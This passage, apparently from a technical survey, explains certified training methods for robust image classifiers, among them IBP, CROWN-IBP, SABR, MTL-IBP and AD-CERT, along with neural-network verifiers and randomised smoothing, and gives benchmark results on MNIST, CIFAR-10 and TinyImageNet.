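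With this method, they trained an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of more than 94.2% at ε = 0.1. Other researchers' concurrent method guaranteed only 65% and worked only for two-layer networks. The bound they used to train the network can also screen new images afterward. If it shows that no allowed change to an image alters the network's answer, that image can't be an allowed perturbation of one that the network classifies differently. Some harmless images also fail this check.

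The main drawback is computation time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that linear relaxations can slow training by a factor of hundreds.

### IBP training

IBP is fast enough for large networks, but its bounds are extremely loose at the start of training. Each affine layer multiplies the radius of an interval by the sum of the absolute weights that feed into a neuron. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) measured this factor at 10 to 100 for most layers. A ReLU shrinks the radius, but usually not enough to offset this, so the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

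Gowal and colleagues made IBP training work with a mixed loss and a gradual schedule. The loss was

κ · L(clean image) + (1 − κ) · L(IBP bound).

They started with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. They then lowered κ to 0.5 and slowly raised ε to its final value, so the weights could adapt while the intervals were still narrow. Training with a larger final ε than the one used in testing sometimes gave better results. They also merged the last layer with the subtraction of scores, because bounding two scores separately doesn't account for the neurons they share.

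Gowal and colleagues raised certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from the previous best of 80.7% to 92.0%, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was only 6.1%, compared with 0.1% for always guessing the same class.

These results were surprising because IBP gives useless bounds on most networks. Training with IBP changes the weights until the bounds become tight, and the network then suits IBP better than it suits other methods. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with IBP and computed their certified accuracy with IBP and two linear relaxations, Wong and Kolter's and the generally tighter CROWN.

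| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN | Wong and Kolter's relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94.2% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 89.3% | 34.7% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 41.3% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 26.7% | 17.3% | 8.6% |

IBP can give a tighter lower bound than a linear relaxation at some neurons. To compute its bound in one backward pass, Wong and Kolter's method replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single sloping line, z ≥ uv/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, this line allows a ReLU output of −0.5 when v = −1, while IBP keeps the output at or above zero.

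### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches to make the start of training more stable. Their method, CROWN-IBP, first uses IBP to find limits for the neurons inside the network, then makes one backward pass with CROWN to find tighter limits on the margins. The loss is

κ · L(clean image) + (1 − κ) · L(bound from (1 − β) · q_IBP + β · q_CROWN-IBP),

where q_IBP and q_CROWN-IBP are the two lower limits on each margin. Because both limits are valid, so is any weighted average of them, and the second part of the loss remains a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. During training, β falls from 1 to 0. The network therefore starts with the tighter limits and finishes with pure IBP.

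CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bound propagation (IBP) with a backward CROWN pass, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 from 44.1% with IBP alone to 54.0%, and on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 91.5% to 93.0%. The backward pass takes longer when there are more classes, because CROWN computes a separate bound for the margin between the true class and each other class.

By 2021, researchers had found that batch normalisation, specially scaled starting weights and an added penalty allowed plain IBP to be trained in much less time without the mixed loss. With these changes, IBP reached 35.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 33.4% for CROWN-IBP.

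### Why looser bounds train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed that training with a strictly tighter bound can give lower certified accuracy in practice, although they proved that this could not happen if the optimiser always found the best weights. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five different bounds, and certified each network at ε = 0.3 with the bound used to train it.

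| Bound | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bound only | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

The tightness figure summarises how many images each bound can certify on one normally trained network over a range of ε. The hBox method uses intervals for ReLUs whose input can change sign, and exact linear relations everywhere else.

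Jovanović and colleagues explain the results by two further properties. A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. CROWN has this problem because it switches between two lower bounds for a ReLU with input v in [l, u] and output z: z ≥ 0 when −l ≥ u, and z ≥ v otherwise. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with |x| ≤ 1 and one weight w close to zero. The true minimum is 1. CROWN also gives 1 when w is zero or slightly negative, but when w is slightly positive it uses z ≥ x + w, and its bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The bound is flat just before the drop, so its gradient there is zero and training can't use it to avoid the drop.

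Sensitivity is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the IBP limits change in straight segments. With the linear relaxations, the limits are ratios of polynomials whose degree can be very high. For three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the maximum degree for CROWN is 60,000 by the formula in Jovanović and colleagues. A function like this can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

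The table covers only five bounds, and the methods differ in other ways too, so it cannot isolate the effects of the two properties. A more controlled experiment loosened IBP's intervals by a set amount and made their limits jump as the weights changed. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps, but with a thousand times as many jumps and about the same tightness, it averaged 57.0% and varied widely between runs. This is good evidence that discontinuities reduce certified accuracy, although they made no difference when the loosening was very small.

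Jovanović and colleagues tried many variants of the tighter bounds to repair them, but fixing one property often made another worse, and none did better than IBP. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different cause. Training with a linear relaxation kept the network's weights small, and they suspected that this left the network too little capacity to fit the images.

### Combining bounds with attacks

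IBP also restricts a network too much, especially when ε is small. The training loss includes the looseness of the bound, so the network has to reduce that looseness even on images where it is already robust. In Müller and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, an IBP-trained network classified only 66.8% of clean images correctly.

Adversarial training gives higher clean accuracy but produces networks that are hard to verify. Müller and colleagues used IBP to count the ReLUs whose input could change sign within the allowed range. These made up 1.2% of ReLUs after IBP training and 65.5% after PGD training at the same ε. A verifier may have to consider both signs for each of these ReLUs, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

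Balunović and Vechev combined the two approaches in COLT (2020). *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes COLT as an attack inside the network. COLT computes a region that contains every value an intermediate layer can take, then searches that region for the point with the highest loss. It trains the network layer by layer, which takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 but 27.5% at 8/255, well below IBP's result.

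### SABR

Müller and colleagues proposed a simpler combination, SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example for each image.

1. Run PGD to find a perturbed image x* with a high loss.
2. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Clip x* to within ε − τ of the clean image, so that the whole box lies inside the allowed range.
4. Pass the box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting bound.

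With λ = 1, the box fills the allowed range and the method is IBP training. As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a point and the method becomes PGD training.

In the earlier example, take λ = 0.1 and suppose the attack ends at x = 1. The box then runs from 0.8 to 1. ReLU(−x) is zero throughout the box, so IBP gives the correct minimum of 0.5. But if the attack starts at x = 0 and stays there, the box runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and IBP gives 1.3. The true minimum over the full range is lower, so the loss from the small box is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss over that range.

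Giving up the guarantee during training made the networks more accurate. At ε = 2/255, SABR raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.8% to 79.2% and certified accuracy from 52.9% to 62.8%. Müller and colleagues proved that, under conditions typical of trained networks, the average width of the intervals after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with their width before it, so shrinking the box removes a disproportionately large share of the looseness.

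The certified figures depend on a strong verifier. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the share of images that plain IBP could certify fell quickly, even though training used IBP. The share that their most precise verifier could certify rose at first and fell only when λ became very small.

### TAPS, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP

*TAPS* (2023) also combines IBP with PGD in one network. It uses IBP to bound the values at an intermediate layer, then runs PGD inside the resulting box to attack the remaining layers. The attack returns a single point, so the method needs a rule for passing the gradient from that point back to the limits of the box. This rule, called a gradient connector, allows both parts of the network to train together. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full range.

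De Palma and colleagues showed that mixing the two losses directly works about as well. If L_attack is the loss on the adversarial image and L_IBP is the IBP bound, their MTL-IBP loss is

(1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP,

and their Exp-IBP loss is

L_attack^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α.

The MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP losses both equal the attack's loss at α = 0 and the IBP bound at α = 1. In the example, the attack's loss is 0.47 and the IBP bound is 0.97. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives 0.72 and Exp-IBP gives 0.68. Exp-IBP never exceeds MTL-IBP for the same α, because Exp-IBP takes a geometric average of the two values, which cannot exceed the ordinary average that MTL-IBP takes.

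These mixed losses can fall below the true worst-case loss. If the attack in the example stays at x = 0, its loss is 0.20 and MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives 0.28, but the true worst case is 0.47. Training with SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP therefore does not guarantee robustness unless a verifier also checks the trained network, one image at a time.

The attack in MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP is often weak. De Palma and colleagues used eight steps on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, but a single step from a random start in their other main experiments. The best α was about 0.5 at 8/255, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. Verifiers work better when ε is small, so training can put less weight on the bound.

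The table shows the best CIFAR-10 results that De Palma and colleagues collected for each method.

| Method | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.1% | 56.2% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| SABR | 79.9% | 63.3% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| STAPS | 79.8% | 63.0% | 52.8% | 34.7% |
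| MTL-IBP | 80.1% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| Exp-IBP | 80.6% | 61.7% | 54.0% | 35.0% |

Combining attacks with bounds clearly helps at 2/255. At 8/255, the newer methods mainly improve clean accuracy, and certified accuracy has hardly changed since IBP. Differences of a percentage point or less between the last four rows mean little, because the networks vary in width and researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the test images.

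Careful tuning can matter more than the choice of loss. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, MTL-IBP reached 26.1% certified accuracy, compared with a published 21.4% for SABR. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it did about as well as their own methods. Fan and Li had also trained with an equal mix of the two losses in 2021, using a layer-by-layer scheme like COLT's, and IBP could certify 26.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. MTL-IBP reached 34.6% with the same mix, and De Palma and colleagues attribute the improvement to simpler training and better starting weights and penalties.

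TAPS and SABR both aim for a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested whether greater accuracy leads to better results, using a slow but precise verifier to estimate the worst-case loss on held-out images. The α that gave the best overall results did not always give the loss closest to the verifier's. Overestimating the loss worked better at 2/255, and underestimating it worked better at 8/255.

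### Verification after training

An incomplete verifier, such as IBP or CROWN, computes one set of bounds and is inconclusive if they are too loose. A complete verifier continues until it proves robustness, finds an adversarial perturbation, or runs out of time. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into easier cases whenever the bounds are too loose.

In the example, one split is enough to prove that the network is robust. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and IBP gives a minimum margin of 0.5. The case with x between −1 and 0 gives the same result. A large network may need a huge number of splits, and no known algorithm avoids this in every case.

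A yearly competition compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won. This verifier runs on GPUs and combines branch and bound with linear bounds that it tightens by gradient ascent. One set of problems came from six networks that a competition organiser had trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

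| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

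At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the standard one. The verifier also timed out on more than twice as many images for the wide network. If all the undecided images were robust, robust accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one, so either network could be the more robust. Better verifiers could therefore raise certified accuracy without changing the training.

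A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main part of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 problems, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations, so an image very close to the boundary between classes can get different answers on different software. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

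### Randomised smoothing

A different route to guarantees avoids calculating limits inside the network. In randomised smoothing, the method of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a program adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy images, so it can change the share of votes for each class only by a limited amount. If the winning class has a probability of at least p, with p above 0.5, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

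R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give R = 0.64.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the program must estimate p from a sample. There is a small chance, which the user sets in advance, that the estimate is too high and the certificate is wrong. The method works with any network, including ones too large for other verifiers, but Müller and colleagues put the extra running time at about 100 times that of an ordinary classifier.

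It is also better suited to limits on Euclidean length than to limits on the max norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a guarantee of R = 0.64 covers max-norm perturbations only up to about 3/255.

Multi-step attacks improve this method too. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which trains the network on images made by attacking the smoothed classifier. At each PGD step, SmoothAdv averages the network's class probabilities over several noisy copies of the image and follows the gradient of the loss on that average. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the paper reports greater guaranteed robustness to Euclidean perturbations than all earlier methods. Unlike MTL-IBP, SmoothAdv needs no bound in its training loss, because the certificate depends only on how often the trained network gives the same answer under noise.

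## Attack-trained and certified networks compared

Published results are far worse for certified training than for adversarial training, but the two sets of results usually come from very different networks. The most robust attack-trained networks for CIFAR-10 have hundreds of millions of weights and train on millions of generated images. Researchers test certified training mainly on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, using only the original images. When both methods use CNN7 at ε = 8/255, certified training gives about 5 percentage points less robust accuracy and 20 points less clean accuracy than adversarial training.

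### The same network trained both ways

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used an adversarially trained CNN7 as the teacher for a second CNN7. They trained this student with AD-CERT, which combines attacks with IBP bounds. They then attacked both networks with AutoAttack and tried to certify them with α,β-CROWN.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
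|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
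| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 was trained with EDAC, a variant of PGD training that searches for adversarial examples that the network classifies with less confidence. This choice hardly affects the comparison, since a teacher trained with plain PGD on the same schedule had 76.1% clean accuracy and 42.6% AutoAttack accuracy, and its student had 35.6% certified accuracy.

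"About 0" means that the verifier proved none of the first 10 test images robust within 1,000 seconds each, not that an attack succeeded on all of them. At 8/255, AutoAttack fails on about four in ten images, and it is unknown whether those images are robust. The sample is also small. If the verifier could prove 20% of all test images robust, it would still prove none of ten random ones about one time in nine.

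The true robust accuracy of the 8/255 teacher therefore lies between about 0 and 42.0%, while the student's lies between 35.8% and 36.7%. The teacher is probably more robust. The student would be more robust only if AutoAttack had missed harmful perturbations to the teacher's inputs on more than 5% of the test images. That is possible, but AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 3 points.

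On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the student is provably more robust than the teacher, because its certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy, which can overstate robustness but not understate it. The guaranteed difference is only 15 images out of 10,000.

Another experiment comes close to isolating the downside of the bounds. Melis and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-10 with the attack part of AD-CERT but without IBP. The table compares them with full AD-CERT students of the same teachers.

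| ε | Clean, without IBP | Clean, with IBP | AutoAttack, without IBP | AutoAttack, with IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.6% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 68.4% |
| 8/255 | 77.1% | 53.5% | 41.6% | 36.5% |

Adding the bounds lowered robust accuracy by about 5 points at both radii. It lowered clean accuracy by 23.6 points at 8/255 and by 9.4 points at the other radius.

### The AD-CERT loss

AD-CERT, short for Adversarial Distillation for Certification, relies on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities. Its loss is

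(1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP.

The first term compares the teacher's probabilities for the clean image with the student's probabilities for an adversarial version, made by running PGD against the student. The second term is the IBP bound on the student's worst-case loss. AD-CERT is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label in the attack term. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gap. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.1, the student's scores for the two classes should differ by ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the training objective smoother.

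The teacher's robustness accounts for only part of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a student with an ordinarily trained teacher reached 35.4% certified accuracy, compared with 35.8% for AD-CERT and 34.8% for CC-IBP, a similar method without a teacher. Giving the teacher the adversarial image as input instead of the clean one lowered the result to 35.0%. These differences are small, but AD-CERT's certified accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points over three training runs.

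### The ranking of certified methods

Until recently, most researchers tuned certified training by hand and reported one network per method. Mao, Balauca and Vechev instead tuned every method by grid search in CTBench (2024), a shared code library and benchmark. Better tuning helped both old and new methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised IBP's certified accuracy from 52.9% to 56.0% and MTL-IBP's from 63.2% to 64.4%.

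CTBench found that most of the earlier ranking of these methods disappeared at 8/255. IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP all had certified accuracies between 35.2% and 35.5%, although IBP had clearly lower clean accuracy than MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP kept its lead at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on CTBench and report the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all five settings. The closest competitor on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is CC-DIST, which De Palma introduced in 2026. Like AD-CERT, it learns from an attack-trained teacher, but it matches the teacher's features, the values that enter the final classification layer, instead of its class probabilities. For each feature, CC-DIST mixes the student's value on the adversarial image with its IBP limits, penalises the distance between this mixture and the teacher's value on the clean image, and adds the penalty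 to the CC-IBP loss.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST's published networks have higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT's (81.6% compared with 79.2%) and slightly lower certified accuracy (64.6% compared with 65.1%). When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST themselves with AD-CERT's settings, its certified accuracy was 59.8%, 5.4 points below AD-CERT's in that comparison. Since the published gap is about half a point, most of the 5.4-point gap probably comes from the settings or the teacher. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow it.

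SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison at 8/255, at 40.4%, with 54.8% clean accuracy. It is not a ReLU network, and its design ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. A large enough lead for the correct class therefore proves that no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. SortNet does less well relative to other methods at smaller radii, with 56.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

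Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, criticise comparisons based on a single network per method. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so the winner can depend on which trade-off each method's designers chose to report. They argue that CTBench's tuning often favoured certified accuracy over clean accuracy.

The researchers compare the methods' Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front consists of the networks for which no other setting tried gave higher clean accuracy without lower certified accuracy. For each method and benchmark, an optimisation program ran three searches of 100 training runs, estimating certified accuracy with verifiers that need little computation. The researchers then checked selected networks with α,β-CROWN. The table compares CTBench's results with those of one network from each new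 front.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Clean, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.1% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% | 35.3% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
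| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.3% | 32.6% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.7% | 35.3% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 35.4% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8% | 19.8% | 32.1% | 21.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.4% | 22.1% | 30.8% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.6% | 21.0% | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 27.7% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

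At the smaller radii, SABR now gives the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP, the oldest of them, is still competitive there, and certified accuracy has barely improved since 2018.

Retuning also overturns one of the claims made for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.7% certified accuracy, 2.5 points above AD-CERT, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT is still about half a point ahead at both radii. Kaulen and colleagues did not retune AD-CERT or CC-DIST, which might also improve.

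All these figures are probably too high because they come from tuning on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using held-out training images. Tuning on the test images gave better fronts for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255.

### More attack steps tighten the bounds

CTBench also appeared to show that certified networks could beat PGD-trained ones under attack, on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on how the PGD network is trained. With CTBench's 240-epoch schedule, the PGD network that Melis and colleagues tested reached 35.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly less than the AD-CERT student. With a 30-epoch schedule and a different optimiser, it reached 42.6%. Robust overfitting may explain the lower figure.

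In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned certified training for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. They began by measuring the IBP loss of attack-trained networks. The table shows this loss for CNN7 networks on CIFAR-10 after 160 epochs of training.

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
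| N-FGSM, 1 step | 1,910,000 | 2,930,000 | 3,310,000 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 1,720,000 | 1,010,000 | 213,000 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 979,000 | 357,000 | 26,000 |
| IBP | 1.92 | 2.13 | 2.22 |

Extra attack steps lower the IBP loss even though training never uses the bounds. At 24/255, going from 5 steps to 10 reduced the loss by a factor of eight. De Palma and colleagues think this happens because multi-step training makes the loss closer to linear, which tightens the interval bounds.

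The IBP bounds are still far too loose to certify a single test image for any of the attack-trained networks. The 10-step network's IBP loss is more than 10,000 times ln 10 (about 2.3), the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

### Adding bounds to one-step training

If multi-step training lowers the IBP loss, lowering that loss directly might give one-step training some of the same benefits. De Palma and colleagues tested this with MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs, a penalty of their own that needs less computation.

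ForwAbs estimates how wide the IBP intervals would become if no ReLU narrowed them. It starts with a width of 2ε for each pixel value and multiplies by the absolute weights of each layer in turn:

d₁ = 2ε|W₁|1, dₖ = |Wₖ|dₖ₋₁.

Here 1 is a list of ones. The training loss is the attack's loss plus λ times the sum of the final widths. In the previous section's example, where the margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and |x| ≤ 1, the first layer's intervals each have width 2, so ForwAbs gives a final width of 4. IBP gives 2 because each ReLU halves its interval, but it needs two forward passes instead of one.

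The researchers first tested whether these methods prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step training. They trained a PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with ordinary FGSM. Without bounds, the network lost its robustness about halfway through training at 8/255 and by epoch 3 at 24/255. All three methods prevented this at both radii. The researchers chose the penalty strengths using test results, so the experiment shows that suitable settings exist but not how easy they are to find.

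They then used N-FGSM, the stronger one-step method, and tuned each penalty for AutoAttack accuracy at 24/255 on held-out images. N-FGSM alone often collapsed at 20/255 and 24/255 on the residual network, but all three methods prevented this. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 24/255, averaged over five runs, and includes CNN7 and a five-layer version, CNN5.

| Network | N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | N-FGSM with ForwAbs | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
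|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.7% | 12.9% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| CNN7 | 14.5% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| CNN5 | 15.3% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 15.3% |

On the residual network, Exp-IBP's lead over 5-step PGD is too small to be reliable, since the standard deviation between runs was about 1 point for PGD and 1.3 for Exp-IBP. The lead is clearer on the two shallower networks, and Exp-IBP matched 10-step PGD on CNN5.

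Depth makes the bounds harder to control. Before training, the residual network's IBP loss was more than 10 billion times that of the shallower networks. At this size, the IBP loss either dominates MTL-IBP's weighted sum or has almost no effect on it, depending on α. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, which makes it less sensitive to their size.

The settings tuned to prevent the collapse at 24/255 also substantially reduced the residual network's robust accuracy at 12/255, where N-FGSM works without them. Tuning for each radius separately would avoid much of this loss.

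### IBP against ten attack steps

With longer training, IBP can beat 10-step PGD without using attacks. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, raising ε gradually during the first half. They tuned Exp-IBP and ForwAbs separately at ε = 8/255 and 24/255, and reused the 24/255 settings at 16/255. In the table, AA is AutoAttack accuracy.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AA, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AA, 16/255 | Clean, 24/255 | AA, 24/255 |
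|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.3% | 37.8% | 62.4% | 7.1% | 57.5% | 0.2% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 74.3% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 17.6% | 30.2% | 14.4% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 76.3% | 38.4% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 14.8% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 79.8% | 37.3% | 64.1% | 18.2% | 49.3% | 11.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.1% | 40.1% | 58.4% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 15.1% |
| IBP | 39.4% | 29.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 23.5% | 16.7% |

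At 8/255, 10-step PGD was the most robust. At 16/255, IBP's average was slightly higher, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. At 24/255, IBP was ahead by 1.6 points, and the intervals did not overlap. Combining Exp-IBP with a 5-step attack gave 16.5%, about the same as IBP alone.

IBP's advantage at 24/255 is of limited practical use. A network that always gave the same answer would have 10% accuracy with or without an attack, and IBP's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 6.7 points higher. IBP also had much lower clean accuracy than 10-step PGD, at 23.5% compared with 40.0%. Its main benefit is that almost all of its robustness is provable. IBP's own bounds certified 16.6% of the test images, and 16.7% withstood AutoAttack.

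Adding a small amount of IBP to training can also improve robustness. At 8/255, the network trained with Exp-IBP at α = 0.005 was 1.1 points more robust than the one trained with 5-step PGD, although IBP could not certify any of the Exp-IBP network's answers.

The methods did worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they prevented collapse on the residual network at 20/255 and above, but greatly reduced average robust accuracy at smaller radii. In the 160-epoch experiment at 24/255, robust accuracy was 3.8% for IBP and 4.3% for ForwAbs, compared with 6.2% for 10-step PGD. The curvature penalty ELLE also did much better than the certified methods on CIFAR-100. De Palma and colleagues think that having more classes makes it harder to combine tight bounds with robustness to attacks.

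On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse on the residual network at any tested radius, so there was little to fix. ForwAbs brought small improvements and Exp-IBP almost none, while MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

### Network size and training data

The gap is much wider between the best attack-trained and certified networks of any size. Bartoldson and colleagues' attack-trained network has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The AD-CERT student has 53.7% clean accuracy and 35.8% certified accuracy, and SortNet has 54.8% and 40.4%.

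The record network's robust accuracy is 37.9 points higher than AD-CERT's certified accuracy. As a rough division, about 6 of those points separate the AD-CERT student from its teacher, which has the same design and training images. The other 32 separate the teacher from the record network and reflect the latter's much larger size, generated training images, different loss and longer training. The gap in clean accuracy is 40 points, and about half of it remains when the network and data are the same.

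The 32 points cannot be split precisely between size and data, because the networks differ in both. Data alone can account for several points. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments with 10-step training, adding 500,000 images raised the same network's robust accuracy by 7.6 points.

Certified training may not gain the same 32 points from more data and a larger network. IBP's intervals tend to widen with every layer, and De Palma and colleagues' certified methods did better on their shallower networks. Width seems to help more than depth. Kaulen and colleagues compared several network sizes on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and got very good results with a wider CNN7, though CNN5 and the standard CNN7 also appeared on some of the combined fronts. Scale therefore explains most of the gap between today's best networks, partly because attack training makes better use of it.

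### Training and verification time

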